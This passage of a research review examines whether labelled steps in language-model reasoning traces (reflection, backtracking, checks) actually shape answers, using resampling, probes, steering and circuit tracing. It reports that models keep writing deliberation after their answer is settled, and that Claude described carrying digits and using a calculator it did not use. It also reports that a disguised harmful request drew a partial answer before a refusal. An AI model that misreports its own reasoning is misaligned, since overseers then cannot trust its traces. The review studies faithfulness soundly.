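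The model would probably not have written a trace with a deleted or altered step, so it may respond to the unusual text rather than to the missing or altered content. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes every continuation itself, but it takes a lot of computation. At 50 continuations per step, a 300-step trace needs about 15,000.

Researchers can also force the model to answer straight after the step or let it keep writing first. A plan affects the answer only through the calculations that follow it, so forcing an answer immediately can hide the plan's effect entirely.

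### Do reflections correct the first answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) first compared the successive answers inside each trace, without intervening. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 candidates. The researchers counted everything between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

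More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how well reflection corrects errors, because a reflection can't correct an answer that is already right. The models also reflected more on easier problems, where there was less to correct. A fairer measure is how often the next answer after a wrong one is right. In the Llama and Qwen models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on reflective traces, this was 3.6–5.9%, which is still low.

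Kang and colleagues then tested what happens without the reflections. A small detector model monitored Qwen3-8B's output and ended the reasoning at the first candidate answer. This cut token use by 29.9% and reduced average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. That means about a quarter more wrong answers, though they call the drop modest. The detector may have caused some of the loss, since it could misclassify an intermediate result as an answer and stop the model too early.

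Reflections may be more useful as training data. Kang and colleagues cut traces at each candidate answer from the first to the sixth, then fine-tuned models on the same number of tokens from each resulting set. Models trained on the most reflective set were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective, and better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Whether the training traces contained successful corrections or only confirmations made no consistent difference. So a model can benefit from training on reflective text without getting much better at correcting itself.

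These results cover only what a model does after it has reached an answer. Abandoning a failing approach before then doesn't count as reflection under this definition, although most taxonomies would call it backtracking.

### Which kinds of sentence matter most?

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested every sentence up to the point where the model had settled on its answer. They first used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight categories. The examples here come from a solution that finds the area of a circle.

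| Category | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Problem setup | Restating that the radius is 5 cm |
| Plan generation | Deciding to use the area formula |
| Fact retrieval | Recalling that the area is πr² |
| Active computation | Substituting 5 to get 25π |
| Uncertainty management | Suspecting a mistake and reconsidering |
| Result consolidation | Summarising the area in square centimetres |
| Self checking | Recalculating π × 5² to confirm it |
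| Final answer emission | Stating the answer |

For their first measure, they interrupted the model before and after each sentence, made it answer 100 times at each point, and compared the two sets of answers. Sentences labelled active computation changed the answers most. This is unsurprising, since a model that has to answer immediately will do better if it has already written out the calculation.

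Their preferred measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish. They generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence instead. Often the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, so they kept only the continuations in which it was sufficiently different. The importance of sentence *S* is then:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

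Here *A* is the final answer with *S* in place, *T* is the replacement sentence, and *A′* is the final answer after *T*. The condition *T* ≉ *S* means the two sentences differ in meaning, according to an embedding model. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

By this measure, plan generation and uncertainty management scored highest, above fact retrieval and active computation. A problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has shows why the two measures disagree. The model reasoned that each of the five digits needs four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to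 convert the number to decimal first. The decimal value, 419,430, later led it to 19. Forcing an answer straight after sentence 13 would not reveal this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

The result is plausible, but it comes from only 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time. A single decision can easily change the outcome on such problems. A sentence near the start of a trace also has more opportunity to change the answer than one near the end, so comparing categories at similar positions would be a fairer test.

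### When is a step consequential?

Kullback–Leibler divergence rises whether a sentence moves the model towards the right answer, away from it, or from one wrong answer to another. Du and colleagues instead use advantage, *A* = *Q* − *V*, which is the chance of an outcome after the step (*Q*) minus the chance before it (*V*). The outcome is usually the original trace's final answer, whether right or wrong. They generated ten responses to each of 180 maths problems with three Qwen3 models, and sampled 50 continuations at every step.

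In their geometry trace, the two similar self-checks had advantages of 0 and 0.42. The second, at step 305, raised the number of continuations that reached the final answer from about 26 in 50 to 47 in 50.

Fifty continuations are plenty to detect a jump that large, but not a small one. When the true probability is near 50%, two samples of 50 will often differ by ten points through chance alone. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing one pair of neighbouring samples can reliably detect only a jump of about 28 points. Detecting a ten-point jump this way would take about 392 continuations at every step. They therefore pool the samples from neighbouring steps:

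1. A changepoint algorithm divides the sequence of estimated probabilities into flat stretches. It pays a penalty for each division, which stops it from reacting to every small fluctuation.
2. For each division, they calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities on the two sides differ by more than 0.1, and keep the division if this is at least 95% likely.
3. They discard a division if the jump could plausibly belong to a neighbouring step.

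If one side of a division has 25 steps, the estimate for that side uses 1,250 continuations. This procedure kept 7,563 of the 17,310 divisions that the algorithm proposed. When Du and colleagues ran it on half of the continuations, 97–99% of the steps it picked out also passed on the other half. Only 10–36% of the steps picked out by a simple comparison of neighbouring samples did so. The steps the procedure labels consequential are therefore very unlikely to be sampling noise.

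The procedure's main weakness is in handling gradual progress. Ten steps that each add five percentage points could raise the chance of an answer from 30% to 80%, yet none would meet the definition of a consequential step. In simulations of a steady ten-step climb, the procedure wrongly credited the change to a single step 67% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that such climbs appear in 4–13% of traces, most often with thinking mode on.

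### Which steps had large effects?

Consequential steps are rare, at about 2% of steps from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. Du and colleagues used nearly the same categories as Bogdan and colleagues, and ranked them by the share of steps in each category that were consequential.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Highest in correct responses | Highest in incorrect responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
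| Thinking off | Uncertainty management, self-checking | Final answer emission |
| Thinking on | Active computation, uncertainty management | Final answer emission |

Uncertainty management ranks high in both studies, so expressions of doubt and changes of approach are good places to look for turning points. But one step in 200 was consequential overall, so most expressions of doubt in the thinking traces almost certainly had no large effect. Active computation did much better here than in *Thought Anchors*. One reason may be that Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model and so is less certain to get a calculation right. Active computation ranked first on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while uncertainty management ranked first on the two sets of competition problems.

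Final answer emission ranks high in incorrect responses, which suggests that a model sometimes comes up with its wrong answer at the very end. Du and colleagues also found that, with thinking on, the model usually reached its wrong answers gradually. The probability of the wrong answer rose over many steps in 59% of the incorrect responses, and a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in 24%. With thinking off, sudden rises were more common than gradual ones.

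Du and colleagues also looked at how likely each response was, at each step, to end in the correct answer. This probability was confidently above 50% at every step in 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking off, and in 61% with thinking on. The share also rose from 25% for the smallest of the three models to 39% for the largest. They conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

 

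The starting probability describes complete continuations, including all the reasoning still to come, so a high value at the first step means that the model will reliably work the problem out, not that it has already solved it. Thinking mode could raise the value just because more reasoning follows. The 61% is also somewhat inflated, because Du and colleagues left out the longest fifth of the thinking traces, which probably came from harder problems. Even if none of those had been likely to succeed from the start, the share would still be about 49%, twice the figure without thinking.

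### Can a judge tell which steps matter?

If the text showed which steps were consequential, researchers could ask a language model to judge the steps instead of resampling. Du and colleagues gave four language models the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and asked each model to estimate the step's advantage. They also trained critics by fine-tuning the same models on measured probabilities.

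Du and colleagues scored both with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model ranks consequential steps above the rest. Random guessing scores about 0.02 because few steps are consequential. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. To estimate the best achievable score, or noise ceiling, they used half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half.

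| Predictor | Responses | Score | Noise ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Incorrect | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Correct | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The critics came close to the ceiling only for the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest in incorrect responses. Of these steps, 55–60% were consequential, compared with a ceiling of 61–62%. In correct responses, 8–16% of the top-ranked 0.5% were consequential, compared with a ceiling of 72%. Du and colleagues suggest that incorrect responses may be easier partly because a critic can score well by picking out the step that states the final answer.

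A judge may find a step's advantage hard to assess because it depends on what the model would otherwise have written. The same sentence might help a weak model correct an error but make no difference to a strong one that was about to find the error anyway. Showing the judge a few alternative continuations would test whether the difficulty comes from lacking this information.

### Steps that look useful but do little

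Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it has almost no effect on the model's answer. They test each step by slightly changing the numbers in it, forcing an answer, and measuring how far the probability of the original answer moves. They do this once with the preceding steps intact, to see whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, to see whether the step can lead to the answer without their support. The True-Thinking Score averages the sizes of the two effects:

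$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{nec}}| + |\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{suf}}|\big)$$

The average treatment effect (ATE) here is the probability of the original answer with the step intact minus the probability with the step changed. A step with a score of 0.005 or less counts as decorative, so neither of its effects can exceed one percentage point.

On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers before a correct self-check, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. In another, the model used the check and reached the right answer.

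These shares aren't comparable with Du and colleagues' figures, because a step that moves the probability by five points is neither decorative under one definition nor consequential under the other. Forcing an answer also underrates steps whose benefit comes later, and a sentence that proposes converting a number to decimal may contain no number to change. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, as expected if earlier steps had not yet had time to affect the answer.

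They also removed many steps at once. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and gave it the rest, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. This is good evidence that a low score identifies steps the model doesn't need when it answers. It doesn't show that the model could have written the remaining half without first writing the deleted half, since a discarded attempt might have led it to the method that worked.

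Zhao and colleagues came closer to answering that in a further experiment, where they fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces. The model then wrote shorter traces of its own with the same accuracy on MATH (88%). The paper reports a 66% reduction, but its own results show a fall from 732 tokens to 488, which is a third. The model could therefore do without some of its usual text, but much less than the paper claims.

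### Harder problems make the text matter more

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that the model had already answered correctly, put an error into one step, cut off everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, it had either ignored the error or corrected it. If it followed the error to a wrong answer, they counted the error as carried through.

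| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B's usual accuracy | Errors carried through, Gemma | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama were both more likely to follow an error on the benchmarks they found harder. The R1-distilled model carried through fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K. This fits the pattern if difficulty is judged by the model's own accuracy, which was higher on MMLU (52.4% against 38.5%), but Jia and Mu regard the model as an exception because of this result. Its rates may be low because Jia and Mu changed the solution it writes after its chain of thought, which presumably left the original reasoning available to it.

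The benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, and Jia and Mu changed numbers in GSM8K but mostly inserted false statements in the other two. Their best evidence compares subjects within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error stay the same. Gemma carried through 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those in global facts. The kind of error can matter too. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, Gemma carried through 64.5% of changed numbers but only 18.6% of false statements.

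Automatic labelling exaggerated the differences between benchmarks. In a random sample, two human annotators found that 24% of errors were carried through on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% in the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and none for GSM8K, so the ranking of the benchmarks stayed the same. A harmless rewording of the same steps would be a useful control, since any change might cause a model to make a mistake on a problem it can barely solve. But Jia and Mu find that wrong continuations reuse more of the inserted text than continuations that ignore the error, so the error itself probably causes many of the failures.

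Errors near the start of a trace carried through more often than errors near the end (33.5% against 22.5%). Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for position, but the two tests measure different things. An early error has more later steps to spread through if the model keeps writing, while a forced answer depends more on what the model has just written.

Du and colleagues' results also fit the link with difficulty. Responses to easier benchmarks were less likely to contain any consequential step, while responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained one. Kang and colleagues found more reflections on easier problems, so a high presence rate for reflection may come largely from problems where it makes little difference.

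### When another step would have done the same work

The main objection to these measures is that a step can matter and still have no measured effect, because something else would have replaced it. Suppose a model miscalculates 17 × 24 as 398 and then writes two checks, each with a 90% chance of catching the error. With both checks, it corrects the error 99% of the time. Removing one check lowers that rate to 90%, a difference of 0.09, and removing both lowers it to zero. If the checks were tested one at a time, neither would reach a threshold of 0.1, even though the model needs at least one of them to get the correct answer.

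Resampling has a related problem, because *V* includes continuations in which the model writes the same step again. If it writes step *a* with probability π, and *Q′* is the average chance of success after any other step, then *V* = π*Q* + (1 − π)*Q′*. Substituting this into *A* = *Q* − *V* gives *A* = (1 − π)(*Q* − *Q′*), so the difference between writing this step and writing a different one is:

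$$Q - Q' = \frac{A}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose a model writes a check 90% of the time, and succeeds 99% of the time when it does and 49% when it doesn't. The check's advantage over the model's average success rate is only 0.05, but its benefit over the alternatives is 0.50. Du and colleagues derive this relation but don't apply it to their data, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same. Bogdan and colleagues try to solve that problem by filtering for different sentences. But when a model nearly always writes the same thing, few different sentences remain to compare. The filter also can't prevent the model from making the same check a few sentences later, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with such cases.

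A step that the model was certain to write has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues argue that this is not a flaw, since such a step adds nothing to a prediction of the outcome. That is right if the aim is to find turning points, but an advantage of zero does not show that the model did not need the step.

The prompt can make steps redundant too. Du and colleagues took 100 anecdotes in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and asked Qwen3-1.7B whether the writer was at fault. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The model still wrote considerations on both sides, but in most cases they no longer had a large effect on its verdict.

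The tests would give different results for the first of the two checks on 398:

| Test | Likely effect | What it would establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the check and let the model continue | Small | The rest of the trace can replace it |
| Change its total and force an answer | Large | The model uses the number written there |
| Resample from just before it | Small, if the model usually checks | It was not a turning point |
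| Resample, keeping only different next steps | Depends on whether the model checks later | How much this step adds to the alternatives |
| Delete both checks and prevent new ones | Large | The answer depended on checking |

Zhao and colleagues' test with altered context accounts for some of this redundancy, because it weakens earlier steps that could have served the same purpose, and forcing the answer rules out later ones. But the test misses steps that affect the answer through later text. With either version, the model may have done the calculation internally, without relying on the written numbers. Jia and Mu make a similar point about errors that a model ignores. The model's trace might still describe its computation accurately, even though it didn't need the text to reach the answer.

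The test in the last row of the table is the most useful for a claim about verification in general, and researchers would need to run it on many traces. Kang and colleagues' early stopping comes close because it removes everything after the first answer at once. Most of those reflections changed nothing individually, but cutting them all lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.8 points. A better version would block only the checks, including those a model makes before it has an answer.

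## Do the labels match anything inside the model?

Blocking every check in a trace can show whether the model needs the checks to reach the right answer, but researchers need the activations to tell whether the network recalculates 17 × 24 when it writes "let me check" or just copies the 408 it already has.

### Probes, steering and circuit tracing

A probe takes the activations at some point in the network, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and predicts a label from them. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the probe on passages that a judge has labelled and test it on new ones. If it predicts well, the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but the network may not use that information.

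Steering changes the activations while the model writes. Researchers usually find the direction of the change by the difference of means:

$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-}\mathbf{a}(p)$$

Here *D*<sub>+</sub> is a set of passages with the behaviour, *D*<sub>−</sub> is a comparison set, and **a**(*p*) stands for the activations for passage *p*. Adding **u** to the activations should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make it less common. According to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), most researchers think such vectors strengthen computations the network can already do rather than add new ones.

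Circuit tracing follows one output back through the network. Researchers approximate the network with units called features, each of which responds to something fairly recognisable, such as numbers ending in 6. They graph how the active features contributed to the output, then test the graph by suppressing or boosting some of those features in the real model.

| Method | A successful result for the check on 17 × 24 | What it leaves open |
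| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | The activations predict the label "verification" | Whether they reflect more than the words "let me check" |
| Steering | Adding a direction makes the model write more checks | Whether those checks recompute anything |
| Circuit tracing | The second 408 depends on features for 240 and 168 | Whether other checks work the same way |

### Steering a model towards backtracking

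*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* has some of the clearest evidence that labelled behaviours correspond to something in the activations. The researchers had GPT-4o label traces from models distilled from R1, then calculated vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge. They included the token just before each labelled passage to capture the point where the model moved into the behaviour. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing made those behaviours more common, and subtracting the vectors made them rarer. Most of the vectors also pointed in clearly different directions, so the network seems to distinguish the behaviours to some extent.

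Success was measured by the share of tokens labelled with each behaviour. A vector that made the model write "Wait, maybe there's another approach" at random would pass this test as well as one that made it better at detecting dead ends. A more demanding test would use partial solutions like Kou and colleagues', some of which contain an inserted error. A vector that affects error detection should increase backtracking mainly after the errors, while one that affects wording should increase it about equally in solutions with and without an error.

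Errors in the labels can also carry over into the vectors. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when researchers locate a behaviour by keyword, some passages contain the keyword without showing the behaviour, and these dilute the resulting vector.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same traces through both models and calculated a backtracking vector from each. The best vectors came from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. The two models' vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Adding the base model's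 vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already had.

They also used the logit lens to test whether the vector simply makes the word "wait" more likely. This method treats activations from partway through the network as if they were its final output and reads off the words they favour. The base model's vector didn't favour "wait" or "but", so later layers must turn it into those words. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation based on wording, but it isn't evidence that the vector represents backtracking. The vector might represent something more general, such as a sentence that leaves a point unresolved, after which the reasoning model has learned to write "Wait".

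Two other results make this more likely. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "Wait" more often, though much less than adding the vector did. The vector also worked poorly as a probe for backtracking, because its direction was present in many passages without backtracking and absent from some passages with it. A direction can therefore steer a behaviour well without being a good way to detect it. Ward and colleagues suspect that this direction is one of several signals that together lead to backtracking.

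### Building a taxonomy from the activations

In these experiments, people or language models assigned the labels by reading text. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) instead started from the activations and named the categories afterwards. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence of a trace and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that had to describe each sentence using a few categories from a set of 5 to 50. A language model then named each category after reading its sentences. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 14 of the 15 categories matched a human-written label. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder with different random seeds, about 93% of its categories reappeared.

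The activations therefore group sentences in ways that people recognise. But a sentence's average activations also contain information about its words, so sentences that begin with "Wait" might be grouped together only because they share that word.

Venhoff and colleagues then used the categories to make base models reason. A base model wrote the solution while its reasoning counterpart processed the same text. Whenever the two favoured different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and added that category's vector to the base model's activations. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed. If the base model scored 40% alone and 70% with the added vectors, and the reasoning model scored 80%, the vectors would have closed 75% of the gap.

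The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average for models trained only with reinforcement learning, while steering only 5–12% of tokens, and about 11% for models distilled from R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours that its base model can already produce, while distillation adds new ones. This fits two other results. Ward and colleagues couldn't make a base model backtrack with vectors from a distilled model's traces, and Kou and colleagues found that models usually pick up "wait" from fine-tuning data.

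The 76% is impressive, but the categories may not account for all of it. The researchers used the reasoning model to find every point where the base model was about to write something different, and they trained the vectors to make the base model's next token match the reasoning model's. Both steps could help regardless of what the categories mean. Intervening at the same points with the vectors shuffled among the categories would show how much of the result depends on using each behaviour's vector at the right point.

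### Can a probe read the labels?

Nyandwi and colleagues trained probes for all nine of their main behaviours on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen trace with the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen trace without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Behaviour | AUC, all traces | AUC, incorrect traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
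| Knowledge alignment | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Evidence citation | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Goal tracking | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Confidence calibration | 0.78 | Too few examples |
| Self-correction | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Planning | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Self-awareness | 0.67 | Too few examples |
| Hypothesis testing | 0.64 | 0.56 |

All nine probes did better than chance. Their scores barely changed on correct traces alone, so the probes weren't mainly detecting right answers. The scores were lower on incorrect traces, but there were only 238 of those, so these figures are less certain.

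The probes' success is unsurprising, because the judge assigned the labels by reading the same traces that the researchers ran through the model to get the activations. In the researchers' examples, self-correction tends to come with "wait" or "actually", and hypothesis testing with "alternatively" or "suppose". A probe could score well above 0.5 by picking up these words. The activations came from layer 35 of 36, close to the output, where they probably contain a lot of information about wording. The researchers also tried five positions in each trace and reported the best, which raises the scores slightly.

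A classifier trained only on word counts would be a useful baseline. If it did as well as the probe, the activations would add nothing to the evidence from the text. Researchers could also train a probe on ordinary checks, then test it on announcements with no check after them and on unannounced recalculations. If the probe detects checking rather than wording, it should score the recalculations higher. Similarly, a steering vector that affects checking should increase unannounced recalculation too.

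### Writing on after the answer is settled

Probes can also be used to predict the model's final answer while it is still reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions, and compared three predictions at each point in a trace. The first came from a probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far, because probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The second came from cutting off the trace and making the model answer. For the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far and identified the answer the reasoning had reached, or replied "N/A" if it hadn't reached one.

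On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. In one case, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question and went through all four options three times. On the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

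Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a performativity rate, which measures how much faster Gemini's accuracy rises over the trace than the probe's. If Gemini's accuracy rose steadily by 50 percentage points and the probe's by 10, the rate would be 0.4. For R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its activations.

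The name "performative" suggests pretence, which the rate can't show. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer may still go through the other options and name the answer only at the end, and their account would get a high rate too. There is good evidence, however, that the model didn't need much of the text. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso found a similar pattern in models without special reasoning training. They could often predict these models' answers from activations at the last token before the chain of thought.

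In *Reasoning Theater*, labelled behaviours match what happens inside the model better than the title suggests. Gemini labelled backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's MMLU-Redux traces. These made up 2.0% of steps in the roughly 41% of traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the rest. The abstract's claim that such steps appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts is too strong, because if all traces had the same number of steps, around a quarter of the labelled steps would be in the consistently confident traces.

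Boppana and colleagues also looked for a link between individual steps and changes in the probe's confidence. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large change as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond, this pattern disappeared. In gpt-oss, the labelled steps tended to come before the changes. The results also depended heavily on the window size and the definition of a large change. A reconsideration is therefore weak evidence that the trace as a whole involves uncertainty, and hardly any evidence that the model changed its answer at that moment.

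### When judges and activations disagree

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the same kind of gap step by step in nine models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer after each step, and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the labels given to mismatched steps, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", which the researchers describe as deliberation that continues after the model has settled on its answer.

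Many of those steps may not fit that description. The published criterion counts a mismatch as confabulated if the estimated probability barely changes, whether it stays high or low. A step can therefore qualify without any sign of an earlier commitment if the text has already given the answer but the logit lens still shows a low probability. In Gemma 3 27B, a quirk of the architecture compresses the probabilities, and all 5,880 mismatches counted as confabulated, although none of the model's traces met the criterion for early commitment. Across all the models, about 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the logit lens didn't show a commitment at least two steps before the text gave the answer.

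Li, Yang and colleagues also found that cutting a trace at a confabulated step reduced accuracy by 7.8 percentage points less than cutting it at a random step. This suggests that the model often didn't need the steps that followed, but the same result would be expected if the answer was already in the text by then. The study is good evidence that the logit lens and the text often disagree, but weaker evidence about which shows the answer first.

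It also compares the activation-based labels with labels from three language-model judges on 300 traces. The judges agreed well with one another by one measure (an AC1 of 0.78) but poorly by another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.362). The two measures differ because 82% of the judges' labels were "premature convergence". The judges' majority label matched the activation-based label in only 24% of cases. Li, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that performative steps look like real deliberation to a reader.

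Much of the disagreement comes from the study's design. The judges gave each whole trace one label, while the detectors labelled individual steps, and several detectors could respond to the same step. A judge can correctly label a trace "premature convergence" because the model settles early, even if the trace also contains a dozen confabulated steps. If the 300 traces were spread evenly over the five types, a judge that always answered "premature convergence" would match 20% of the time, so 24% may be little better than chance.

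The categories also describe a relation between text and activations, and a judge can't tell from the text alone whether the logit lens had already favoured the answer. According to the main text, the judges saw only the chain of thought, but according to the appendix they also received summary signals from the analysis, so it isn't clear what they based their labels on. Either way, the 24% doesn't apply to labels such as verification or backtracking, which a reader can assign from the text.

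### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between described and actual computation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another computed from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. Together these give the model's answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

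When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The circuit had no carrying step. A model trained on people's worked solutions would learn to describe carrying whether or not its own circuits use it.

Studies of other models have also found unfamiliar methods of addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a "Clock" algorithm. This is similar to moving an hour hand forward six hours from 8 to 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers.

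The Claude example is weaker evidence against reasoning taxonomies than it seems. The model answered immediately and explained afterwards, so the explanation wasn't a chain of thought. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, it could have used the written 1 to calculate the tens. Each small sum might still rely on an unfamiliar circuit, but the label "decomposition" would accurately describe the calculation as a whole.

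The same researchers also traced circuits in real chains of thought, and the text only sometimes seemed to match them. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its circuits computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the circuits suggested that it was guessing. A judge could reasonably label both passages as computation.

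They found a partial match for a behaviour that resembles self-correction. Given a disguised harmful request, Claude began to answer, but after one sentence it wrote "However" and refused. Features for harmful requests contributed to the "However", as the label would suggest. But features for the start of a new sentence also contributed, and Claude was somewhat more likely to continue the harmful answer when asked not to use punctuation. The timing of the apparent change of mind therefore depended partly on grammar.

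Circuit tracing has its own limits. A network's attention patterns control which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features and held these patterns fixed, Claude refused directly. When they suppressed the features but let the patterns change, it continued with the harmful answer, so the graph had missed an important part of the mechanism. In other experiments, the researchers had to boost features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Circuit tracing can give the most direct evidence for a mechanistic claim, but so far it covers only individual examples.

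### Does the reasoning happen in the text?

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should study the activations by default and treat the text as only a partial view of them. Wang compares three possible explanations for why models do better when they reason at length: the meaning of the written steps, the sequence of internal states, or just the extra computation that comes with more tokens.

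These explanations predict different results for 17 × 24. If the meaning of the text matters most, changing a written 408 to 418 should change the answer. If the internal states matter most, changing the activations that represent the total should have a larger effect than changing the text. If extra computation is enough, replacing the working with the same number of meaningless tokens should do little harm.

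Wang thinks the evidence favours the view that reasoning happens in the model's internal states. Probes can often predict an answer before the text gives it, and in some experiments steering a few features improved reasoning without any chain of thought. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why those particular features matter. Wang accepts that not all of these experiments controlled for the amount of computation, and calls the conclusion a working hypothesis. The hypothesis would be less plausible if well-controlled experiments repeatedly found that changing the text had more effect than changing the activations.

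The strongest reply is that written tokens are inputs to later computation. A standard 36-layer model such as Qwen3-4B can also use the activations of earlier tokens, but each layer can only use those from lower layers. If the model works out a value at layer 30, layers 31 to 36 can use it at later tokens, but the first 30 can't. Once the model writes the value down, all 36 layers can use it. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can handle therefore has to pass through the text. Meaningless dots give the network more room to calculate in parallel, but they can't carry a result forward because every dot is the same.

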